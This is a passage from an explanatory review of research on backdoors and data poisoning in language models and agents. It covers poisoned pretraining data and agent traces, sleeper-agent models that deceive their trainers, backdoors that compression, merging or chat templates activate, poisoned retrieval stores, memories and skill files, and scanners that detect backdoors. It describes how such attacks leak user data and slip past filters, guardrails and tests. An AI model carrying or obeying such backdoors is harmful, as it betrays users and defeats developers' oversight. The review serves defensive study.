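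Success rose with model size, but the experiment tested only three sizes, and results varied a lot between seeds. With the ordinary-text trigger, scores for the three agents with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24% to 84%. Post-training was also small by commercial standards, with about 144,000 conversations, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. It is not yet known whether the backdoor would survive a developer's full post-training.

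### Number of documents or share of the data

The two studies look as if they disagree. One needed 250 documents, while the other got its main result with 0.1% of the corpus, which for declarations meant about 500,000. Their documents differ in length, however. Souly's averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu's declarations about 200, so 250 of Hu's documents contain only an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly's. Converting everything to tokens gives a fairer comparison:

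| Study and model | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million weights | Rare string | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Gibberish, before post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion | Rare string | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 0.07% in one sample, 1.4% in 32 |
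| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.04% in one sample, 0.8% in 32 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Ordinary text | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% in 32 samples |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Ordinary text | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 50.9% in one sample, 92.7% in 32 |

With about the same amount of poisoned text, Souly's models reliably produced gibberish, but Hu's agent hardly ever issued its command. These results are compatible because a specific command is probably harder to learn than gibberish, and Hu's models had been through post-training. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their own pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training.

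Souly's finding predicts that the number of poisoned documents needed for a given backdoor stays about the same as models and corpora grow together. Hu and colleagues tested three models of different sizes, giving each 50,000 poisoned documents and an amount of clean data roughly proportional to its size. In 32 samples, the rare string succeeded on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These figures should be similar if the number of poisoned documents decides success, and should fall steadily if their share of the training data does, but they rise and then fall. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance differences between runs may well be larger than the effect in question. The near-constant count is therefore well supported for backdoors that produce gibberish but, in practice, untested for agents.

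The abstract of Hu's paper is easy to misread because its two figures come from different triggers. The 92% success at a poison rate of 0.1% is for the ordinary-text trigger. The claim that success stays positive down to 0.0005% is for the rare string, and "positive" there means 1.4% of prompts in 32 samples. With the ordinary-text trigger, 250 documents had no effect at 4 billion weights, and 2,500 left no trace in the finished agent at 1.7 billion. An attacker could need anywhere from a few hundred to half a million documents to plant this backdoor, the more dangerous of the two.

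So a supplement maker with four hundred forum posts could perhaps plant a crude backdoor in a base model, such as one that makes it output gibberish, but these experiments give no evidence that the same posts could make a finished agent run a chosen command.

### Poisoning the data for post-training

Post-training datasets are much smaller, so an attacker who can reach them needs less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

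Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied agents that learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent's work. The payload was a tool call that sent a user's private data or current goal to the attacker. They tested customer-service and web-browsing agents under three threat models.

In the first, the attacker supplies some of the traces. Among roughly 4,000 customer-service traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave the attack a 1% success rate, and 100 gave it 97%. The attack on web agents took more poisoned traces. The smallest number with any effect was 225, and 454, or 1% of the data, gave a 99% success rate. With such a sharp threshold, the effect of partial cleaning is hard to judge, because removing half the poisoned traces could end the attack or leave it almost intact.

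In the second threat model, the attacker publishes a base model that already has a backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool, which poisons the training data without the attacker touching the dataset directly. Developers often collect traces by having a capable "teacher" agent do tasks, and the hidden instructions can make the teacher leak data. Those traces then become training examples for a smaller "student". In the web version, one model assigned a goal to each trace and another discarded traces that made little sense, but enough poisoned traces still got through for the attack to work.

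Boisvert and colleagues checked whether the student was just falling for hidden instructions, as untrained models also do. After fine-tuning, the hidden text's success rate on the student rose from 17% to 100% in customer service and from 41% to 92% on the web. Some of the increase might come from the student getting better at using tools, so a student fine-tuned only on clean traces would have been a better comparison. But the rise in customer service is large enough that this probably isn't the whole explanation.

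Measuring task success did not reveal the poisoning. Agents poisoned through the supplied traces completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained agents and many more than the model they started from, so a developer would have seen an improvement.

Coding agents are a natural target for this kind of attack because they routinely run commands. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe remote code execution through both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. *Kerkoporta* (2026) assumes an attacker who runs the post-training. Its method fine-tunes a model on about 15,000 coding tasks, then uses reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 more. For models of 4 and 9 billion weights, the reinforcement learning ran on four data-centre GPUs, which a small company could afford. The study measures stealth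 by comparing the backdoored model's scores on two coding benchmarks with those of a clean model, so it tests only whether ordinary benchmarks reveal the backdoor.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Training changes a model's weights only in response to the training examples, so if no clean example includes the trigger, training on clean data doesn't directly discourage the payload. The backdoor can then fade only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. How much it fades has varied widely between experiments.

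In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known of these experiments, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to misbehave on a trigger, for example to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave another. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, and were most likely to do so in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to look for new defences.

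Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to the real trigger, apparently because they had learned to recognise it more exactly. Training on the failures that testers find can therefore make output tests less useful, by removing the misbehaviour on other prompts that would have led testers to the trigger.

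These attackers controlled the fine-tuning. Backdoors from poisoned pretraining data have been less durable. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Safety training contains many harmful requests, so it may act directly on backdoors that unlock harmful answers and barely affect those that produce gibberish. But Souly's own backdoors did not persist. Both teams' post-training experiments also used smaller models and simpler methods than Hubinger's.

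Hu's ordinary-text trigger is unusual because it survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with almost no loss. It is probably the strongest evidence so far that a contributor's backdoor can reach a finished product, though achieving the same poison rate in a real corpus would be very costly. The backdoors Hu planted through demonstrations mostly disappeared, even though they used the same triggers and payload, so the way the attacker writes the poison can matter as much as the later training.

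In the second threat model of Boisvert and colleagues, the attack's success rate stayed above 90% for customer-service agents after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and at 100% for web agents, even though the clean web data came from the source they had originally poisoned. However, these backdoors were very strong to begin with, because half of the customer-service data and a quarter of the web data had been poisoned. They did not test reinforcement learning, but they expect that rewarding finished tasks would preserve or even reinforce the backdoor, because the agent still completes the task after leaking the data.

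A developer who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this in over 1,000 evaluations of models whose builder had given them a slanted view of some subject. One defence fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. Another compares the model's output with that of a second model, which the developer must already trust, and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives unusually high probability. Both reduced the slant, but they either made the model substantially less useful or needed a lot of computation.

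### Whether reading the data reveals the poison

A contributor has to leave the poison in data that the developer can inspect. This is a major advantage for the defender in principle, but at pretraining scale, reading the data has the same counting problem as testing the model. If the documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens average 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents are about one in a million. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

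Software can scan all the training data, but it has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and a filter removes three-quarters of them, 250 remain. Souly's documents would be fairly easy to detect because each contains hundreds of random tokens, but real web text also includes plenty of gibberish, and a strict filter would discard some of it.

Hu's declarations are well-formed prose, and Hu and colleagues argue that such text leaves little for filters to detect, but they didn't measure this. They added the poisoned documents to a corpus that others had already filtered, so the documents never went through those filters. The documents may also be easier to detect than Hu and colleagues argue, because they all name the same server. The main experiment used about half a million of them, so a developer who counted how often each web address appears next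 to a command might well notice. This would be less likely with 2,500 documents.

Boisvert and colleagues tested screening with four guardrail models, which developers use to flag harmful text. The models were close to useless on the supplied traces. The best detection rate in customer service was 7.8%, and the model that achieved it also flagged 51.8% of the clean traces, because ordinary customer records contain addresses and card numbers. Hidden instructions on web pages were easier to detect. One model, AprielGuard, caught 69% of the traces involving them and flagged no clean ones.

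Fewer than 400 of the 1,242 poisoned web traces would have remained after that filter. Boisvert and colleagues consider this more than enough for an attack. But in their other web experiment, the attack barely worked with 225 poisoned traces and almost always worked with 454. The remaining number falls between those two, so the outcome is less certain than they suggest. They also tested only general-purpose guardrails. Since the payload always sends data to the attacker's address, a simple search for tool calls to unapproved addresses would presumably have found every poisoned trace. But a defender would have to think of that search first, and it wouldn't help against an attacker who misuses an approved tool.

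Some poisoned training data contains nothing false or dangerous in any single example. In one attack that Das and colleagues study, the attacker asks a capable model questions about, say, a politician, and instructs it to answer negatively. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the questions and answers as training data. Each answer reads like an ordinary opinion, so a reviewer would have to compare many of them to see that they all lean the same way. Asking the trained model about that politician might reveal the bias more quickly.

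Factual errors are harder for a general reader to catch. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced some of a model's training text with false medical articles written by another language model. In one experiment, they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with 2,000 articles about vaccines, which cost about $5 to generate. This raised the amount of harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

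This attack had no trigger. The benchmarks missed the damage because their questions didn't test for it, but targeted tests of the models' outputs did reveal it. Human reviewers who didn't know which model they were judging found more harmful answers from the poisoned ones. An automatic check that compared the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

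Clean-label poisoning uses examples whose labels are correct, so a reviewer who checks each one finds no error. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made a sentiment classifier treat text as positive whenever it mentioned a particular film character. They used about 50 poisoned examples, none of which contained the character's name. They had calculated which other words would have a similar effect on the model during training.

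*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2025) did something similar in language-model pretraining. According to Souly and colleagues, its method teaches a model to respond to specific prompts that never appear in the corpus. A developer who keeps the training data can therefore search it for most triggers, but not all. Crafting the poisoned examples requires detailed calculations of how they will affect training, which should be harder for a contributor who knows nothing about the model.

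Training data can give a model a trait that has no visible connection to the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A teacher trained to behave badly also passed on some of that behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

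The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or nearly the same one. Cloud and colleagues also prove a simplified version of the effect for a teacher and student with identical starting weights. If the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, a small enough step training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student away from that goal. The numbers affect the student only because they reflect how the teacher's weights have changed.

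This method is of little use to an attacker who contributes pretraining data, because no teacher shares the new model's random starting weights. People who fine-tune openly available models are more exposed, because an attacker can download the same model and use it as the teacher. Reading the numbers would not reveal the student's preference for owls, but a single question about its favourite animal might.

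Attackers may be able to avoid both limits. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) adapts subliminal learning to ordinary question-and-answer data and reports that the poison works across different models, including GPT-4.1. Filtering the data did not remove the poison, even when the defender knew how it was made, and neither did having another model paraphrase every example. The paper also reports using the method to plant behaviour that appears only after a password, so a question about owls would not uncover it.

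## Experiments in which the served system differs from the tested one

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tested the same model that the attacker had poisoned. Users often get something else, such as a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version, or a model connected to documents and tools. Test results that are accurate for the original model may not hold for the system people use.

Repeating the test on the final system will usually reveal misbehaviour that the change alone sets off, because it occurs on ordinary inputs. If the misbehaviour also needs a trigger, the tester still has to find the trigger.

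### Compressing the weights

Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to a coarse grid. With a grid spacing of $s$, a weight $w$ becomes $s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$, so at a spacing of 0.1 both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. An attacker can exploit this by training a model to misbehave and working out how far each weight can move without rounding to a different value. The attacker then trains the misbehaviour away at full precision, keeping every weight within its range. The published model behaves well, but quantizing it restores the misbehaviour. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) credits Egashira and colleagues (2024) with the first such attack on a language model.

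The attacker has to get people to download the full-precision model. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no control over what they do with it afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Volunteers make many of the GGUF copies on sharing sites, so they could spread the attack without knowing it.

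Seo and colleagues ran three published attacks on four small models. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned a brand chosen by the attacker rose from 0% at full precision to 76% after compression. But one tampered model already complied with 67% of harmful requests at full precision, so an ordinary safety test would have caught it.

A newer attack plants a few unusually large weights, which widen the spacing of the rounding grid so much that many other weights round to zero. It succeeded on 0% of prompts at full precision and 68.17% after compression. Adding random noise to the weights reduced the success rate after compression only to 58.67%, and with a defence that adjusts how each weight is rounded, the rate was 69.42%.

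Seo and colleagues' defence worked much better. It runs 50 ordinary prompts through the compressed model and gives each layer's full-precision and compressed versions the same inputs. It then finds the main directions in which their outputs differ and adds a correction that restores the full-precision output along them. The full correction cut the attack's success rate to 0.33%, though in their other experiments it raised the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. A smaller correction added only about 3% to the size and left the success rate at 6.92%. Seo and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to hide the difference on ordinary prompts. The method can't be expected to remove a triggered backdoor that the full-precision model already has, because it uses that model as its standard.

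An attacker may not need to supply the main model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, put the attack in an adapter that works on top of a model the victim already trusts. They trained the adapter to answer correctly with the full-precision model but to give wrong answers on one class of inputs with compressed copies of it. One adapter, for content moderation, was trained to label unsafe requests as safe when the model was compressed. At full precision, it mislabeled 7.33% of the targeted requests, the same rate as the benign adapter it was based on. With a common 4-bit compression method, its rate rose to 70.67%, while the benign adapter's rate barely changed.

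The attacker doesn't have to know exactly how the victim will compress the model. With 4-bit compression tools that Li and colleagues hadn't used in training, their adapters succeeded on 40% to 78% of targeted inputs. Their success rate fell to 12% to 16% with 8-bit compression, which changes the weights less.

Retesting works well here because the attack needs no trigger phrase. Li and colleagues tested each adapter on the same labelled questions with both the full-precision and the compressed model, and counted the answers that changed from right to wrong. They rejected an adapter if the share of such answers in any group of questions exceeded a set tolerance. The test rejected malicious adapters in 99–100% of trials and benign ones in at most 4%.

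Those detection rates are for the compression methods the attacker had trained on, where the attack was strongest. The tolerance was 12.5% for moderation but 50% for the other two tasks, labelling financial news and choosing software functions. An attack that succeeded on 44% of its targets, as the attack on financial labelling did in a popular GGUF setting, could pass a 50% tolerance. A lower tolerance would catch more attacks but would also reject more benign adapters that compression has made less accurate. The test questions also have to cover the targeted class. If an attacker targeted requests about one drug, a moderation test without such requests would miss the attack both before and after compression.

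Compression doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a backdoored image-moderation model whose attack success rate was still 100% after both 4-bit and 8-bit compression. On clean inputs, it still agreed with the untampered model at least 98% of the time. Repeating a test on the compressed copy would reveal this backdoor only if the test included the trigger.

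### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning changes a model more than compression does, and the attacker doesn't know what data the victim will use. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the victim's fine-tuning. At each step of the attack, they fine-tuned a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps on general instructions and measured whether the copy misbehaved. They adjusted the original model's weights to make the copy's misbehavior more likely, while training the original to keep behaving normally. The attacker has to publish the starting model but doesn't alter the victim's data.

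In one experiment, researchers tampered with Phi-2, a small open model, to make it mention a brand. The tampered model did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the rate to 65.3% with maths problems, 47.2% with code and 43.8% with medical questions, but only to 0.6% with general instructions, which teach the model to answer normally. An untampered model stayed at 0% throughout.

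In another experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion weights was tampered with so that it would lose its safeguards when fine-tuned. It gave harmful answers to 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on maths and to 94.7% afterwards. Part of this rise would occur without an attacker, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a model's refusals. The untampered model's rate rose from 4.4% to 24.2%.

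Gloaguen and colleagues had mixed results when they varied the victim's choices, although they call the attack robust to them. With the medical data, the brand appeared in 43.6% of answers under their default settings. Doubling the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, cut this to 0.6%, and fine-tuning only an adapter cut it to 8.8%. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that the attack has been shown only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

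A developer who repeats the safety tests after fine-tuning should catch both of these attacks, but may miss them if they measure only the new skill, because a model can get better at maths and still advertise a brand elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that developers could test for the attack before fine-tuning. Compressing the tampered model to 4 bits raised the rate at which it mentioned the brand from 0.3% to 91.8%, and adding enough random noise to the weights raised it to 99.1%. Compressing to 8 bits had almost no effect. An attacker who expected these checks could try to train the model to pass them, but the study didn't test whether that would spoil the attack.

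Retesting is much less useful against another version of the attack, in which fine-tuning activates a backdoor that also needs a keyword. These are the shares of answers from a Llama model with 1 billion weights that mentioned the brand:

| Stage | Without the keyword | With the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| After fine-tuning on code | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 0.1% | 40.1% |
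| After fine-tuning on medical questions | 0.4% | 49.2% |

Even a tester who guessed the keyword would have seen nothing wrong before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a tester who didn't know the keyword would still have seen almost nothing wrong. Gloaguen and colleagues tried compression and noise only on the version without a keyword, so it isn't clear how much those checks would help with the keyword version. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a similar two-part attack on vision models, in which the developer's fine-tuning activates a backdoor that still needs a trigger.

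Merging combines models without any further training. If two developers have fine-tuned the same base model $\theta_0$, changing its weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, a simple merge gives

$$\theta_0+\alpha\Delta_1+(1-\alpha)\Delta_2,$$

where the user picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Merging therefore shrinks the attacker's changes and adds someone else's. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) builds a backdoor meant to survive this even though the attacker doesn't know what tasks the other models were trained for. *RogueMerge* (2026) prepares a malicious model by training it against many simulated merges, including unfavourable ones.

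Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (*All-in-One*, 2026) built models that behave normally as published but turn malicious after compression, merging or pruning (deleting weights to save computation). During training, they rewarded normal behaviour in the model itself and malicious behaviour in randomly altered copies. They simulated compression by adding random noise, pruning by deleting weights or layers, and merging by scaling down the attacker's changes and adding noise.

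They attacked four models to produce three kinds of misbehaviour in each, then applied 13 changes to each resulting model. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time. At a rate of 20%, a tester who tried 20 independent prompts of the right kind would have about a 99% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Retesting is therefore a good way to detect two of the three kinds, inserted content and lost safeguards. The third kind is a backdoor that the change activates, so the tester also needs its trigger.

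Because of these attacks, testing the parts separately is a poor substitute for testing the combined system. The order of the steps can also matter. When Li and colleagues merged their moderation adapter into the main model before compressing it, the attack's average success fell from 75% to 54%.

### Chat templates and system prompts

An attacker can also change the served system without modifying the weights, by editing the prompt template (or chat template), a small program that runs whenever someone uses the model. GGUF files include the template along with the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. The attacker only has to upload a modified copy of a model that people will download.

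Across 18 models, the altered templates reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Without the phrase, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average.

A company that tests the original developer's release and then installs someone else's repackaged copy has not tested the template it uses. Testing the copy may not help either. When the trigger phrase is absent, the altered template gives the model exactly the same input as the original would, so no output test can tell the two systems apart. Poisoned training data doesn't guarantee this match.

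Fogel and colleagues chose phrases that the intended victims would naturally type, so testers might type them too. Testers could still overlook the effect. If one test question in a hundred contained the phrase, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 15% on those questions would lower the overall score by less than one percentage point. A tester would have to look at the wrong answers and notice what the questions had in common.

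The choice of what to monitor matters even more when testing agents. In one demonstration, a checkout form triggered a payload that sent the user's card details to the attacker. This happened in all four trials in which a shopping agent reached the checkout, and the purchase went through normally each time. A test that checked only whether the agent had bought the right items would have passed it, but anyone watching its network traffic during a single purchase would have seen the theft.

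Defences that look for malicious instructions in web pages or emails do little against this attack, because the template adds its instruction at the level of the system prompt. On one set of agent tasks, marking outside content as data made no measurable difference. On another, a defensive instruction cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any ordinary tasks.

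Comparing the template with the one the original developer published is simpler and should reveal the added lines. But many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. Fogel and colleagues also propose a scanner to look for the typical structure of a template backdoor. They expect it would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they don't report testing one, and an attacker could disguise that structure. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, raised no warning about the altered files the researchers uploaded, because its scans look for malicious code, not instructions to the model. The site had over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, so it could plausibly have someone review each template once.

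*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant in which the template always adds an instruction telling the model how to respond if the trigger appears. An operator would find that instruction by reading the full text sent to the model on any request. In Fogel and colleagues' attack, that text would not reveal anything unless the request contained the phrase, so the operator would have to read the template itself.

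An edited system prompt can affect every conversation or only some. The hospital administrator's edit from the earlier example always applies, so a question about the drug should expose it. If the edit applied only to messages containing a code word, a question about the drug without that word wouldn't expose it. In both cases, reading the prompt is easier than testing the model.

### Retrieved documents and stored memories

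A system that retrieves documents is vulnerable to anyone who can edit them, which could be almost anyone if the system searches the web. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites *PoisonedRAG*, an attack that steered a model's answers by adding texts to its document store.

A poisoned document affects a system's answers only while the system retrieves it, so its direct effect ends if the operator deletes it. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, and deleting the original page after training does not undo that change. The same page can be both retrieved and used for training. If the supplement maker's forum posts appear in an assistant's search results, they can influence its answers before any developer trains a model on them.

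A test run without the document store, or before the attacker added the poisoned document, shows nothing wrong. Repeating the test on the live system can reveal the problem, but only with a question that makes the system retrieve that document, so the topic is in effect the trigger. Unlike a tester of poisoned weights, an operator who finds a bad answer can look for its source, because the system can record which documents it used for each answer.

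An agent's memory can also differ between testing and use. Some agents save notes from one session and read them in later ones, so text from a malicious web page could end up in a note and affect the user's work weeks later. Developers usually test agents with an empty memory, but each user's memory soon becomes different. A test would need a copy of the affected user's notes to show what that user's agent will do. Because document stores and memories keep changing, one test before launch can't cover them.

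### Skill files

A skill file contains instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of task, often with example code and scripts. Developers can download skills from public marketplaces much as they install software packages. An attacker only needs to publish a malicious skill and have an agent load it.

Qu and colleagues wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used a language model to expand them into 1,070. The skills contained harmful steps hidden in code examples and configuration files that the agent might copy, rather than direct commands to do harm. The team tested them on eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions. Agents produced harmful code or settings for 11.6% to 33.5% of the skills and ran the harmful part for 2.3% to 27.1%. When the harmful steps were written as plain commands instead, the best-defended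 combination never ran them.

Some of these rates are probably too low because they count technical failures as failed attacks. In one combination, 690 of the 1,070 runs ended in errors, and the agent ran the harmful part in 273 (72%) of the other 380.

Testing the same model in another framework can also be misleading. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful part of 2.4% of the skills in Claude Code, which has its own permission checks, but 27.1% in OpenHands, which relied mainly on the model to refuse. The framework seems to matter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well, since its rate rose from 2.3% to 10.7%, although Qu and colleagues use it as their example of a well-trained model for which the framework hardly matters.

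Testing the agent before it loads the skill cannot reveal the attack. Testing it afterwards is more promising, because many of these skills do harm during their advertised task, without needing a secret phrase to trigger them. The tester could run that task in an isolated environment and record the files the agent changes and the connections it makes. Checking only the finished work would be a weaker test, because some of the skills changed where the computer downloads software from, which may do no visible harm until the next installation. Others acted only after a delay, so a short test could miss them.

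Scanning the skill files caught 90.7% of them without running an agent. Of the 99 that got past the scanner, 27 also got past a model's own safeguards. Checking with several models may help, since only 1.6% of the skills got past all three models tested in Claude Code, compared with 13.5% to 20.5% for each model alone. The makers of OpenHands responded by adding a warning that instructions from a code repository are untrusted. In a follow-up test, the agent refused all three attacks that had previously worked, though three cases are too few to show how well the warning works in general.

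## Experiments on detecting planted backdoors from outputs and from weights

How well a search for a hidden trigger works depends on what the tester has: the model's answers, an idea of what it might do wrong, its weights, a clean model for comparison, or its training data. No feasible search works against every possible backdoor, but experiments can measure how often a search finds the kinds researchers know how to plant.

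### Outputs alone

Testers can't try every five-token trigger, but they can search for the payload instead. When a backdoored model that generates one token at a time has produced the first token of its payload, it tends to produce the rest, even if the prompt contains no trigger. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, uses this tendency. It starts the answer to several ordinary prompts with each token in the vocabulary in turn and records how the model continues. The continuations normally vary with the prompt, so a sequence that the model gives a high probability for every prompt may be a payload. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the search takes at most 50,000 rounds, however long the trigger is.

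Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran BAIT on models trained to repeat one hostile sentence after a trigger. It detected between 43% and 92% of the models in each of three families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It often scored another string above the hostile sentence, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

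Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that BAIT does much worse on models that write code. Ordinary code is repetitive, so if an answer starts with the word "month", a clean model may list the months whatever the prompt was, and BAIT mistakes the list for a payload. It wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models. It also misses real payloads, because a model can write the same insecure code with different variable names each time. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the payload's first token, it recovered the payload from only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

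### Outputs and a suspected behaviour

A tester who knows which mistakes to look for can do far better. The same team built CodeScan, which needs only a model's outputs and a list of vulnerabilities to check. Suppose a tester worries that a coding assistant will build web pages in a way that lets attackers run scripts in visitors' browsers. The tester takes 20 real programs and cuts each one off just before the line that should call a safe function. For each token in a vocabulary, CodeScan adds the token and has the model complete the code. It then compares the structure of the completions line by line, ignoring details such as variable names. If one structure dominates, another language model checks it for the suspected vulnerability.

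The study covered 117 models, 111 of which had 7 billion weights. Among those 111, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right vulnerable code from 81 of them. It also flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, a false-positive rate of 7.41%. Scanning a poisoned model took just under an hour on average. Half of the poisoned models wrote the insecure code in ordinary contexts, and half needed a trigger. CodeScan missed none of either kind because it does not need to find the trigger.

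This is probably the best result so far for output-only testing, but CodeScan would still raise many false alarms if poisoned models were rare. Among 1,000 code models, 10 of them poisoned, a scanner with these error rates would flag all 10 and about 73 clean ones. Someone could check the flagged models fairly quickly, because CodeScan shows the code that raised the alarm. A larger limitation is that the tester must name the vulnerability and supply prompts that lead up to it, so CodeScan would miss a model that inserted a flaw nobody had listed. The main experiments used three well-known kinds of vulnerability.

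In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who knows which bad behaviour to look for can recover the trigger that causes it. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When triggered, a model would comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage one famous person. The triggers included a single token, a short phrase, a set of related names and a style of slang.

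Their simplest method is a token look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which produced about 3.6 million answers per model. They then ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the feared behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

The list of candidates always contained the planted trigger, and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The look-up therefore measures whether a tester would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. The difference is modest for a one-token trigger, which a scan of the whole vocabulary would include, but enormous for a phrase, because a scan of single tokens never tries phrases and there are far too many phrases to list.

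The score of 14 out of 28 is also hard to interpret. Some backdoors barely worked, so no search could find them by their effect. At best, the trigger for a negative tone changed 5% of answers in the model with 7 billion weights and 8% in the one with 70 billion. One of the first places is uninformative because 97% of random tokens also made that model label harmful requests as safe. In another model trained to mislabel requests, where the strongest such backdoor worked every time, a trigger ranked only 23rd because so many random tokens also caused mislabeling. This result conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

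Some triggers were easier to find than the look-up suggests. One model's poisoned data used various names for one US president as the trigger. The names of two other presidents, which were not in that data, also made the model comply with up to 97% of harmful requests. A tester who tried a few politicians' names would have found the behaviour without knowing the trigger.

### Side effects on ordinary tests

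Hughes and colleagues also compared the poisoned models with clean ones fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. On three common benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, average scores differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, they differed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the score, while those that made answers negative raised it.

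This contrasts with Souly's and Hu's experiments, in which ordinary benchmarks showed no sign of the poisoning. The share of poisoned data may explain much of the difference. Most ToxScreen models learned from at most a few thousand fine-tuning examples, 10% of them poisoned, whereas Hu's poison was a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. Opposite shifts on individual benchmarks could also have cancelled out in Hu's average score. Even when a score does shift, a tester can see this only by comparing the score with a matching clean model's, and ToxScreen assumes that the defender has no such model.

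Detecting the other side effect requires no comparison. In a model with 8 billion weights and a backdoor designed to suppress refusals, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a useful warning, and a buyer would be right to reject such a model. But it doesn't show that someone planted a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals, as it did when Gloaguen's untampered model was trained on maths.

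### The weights

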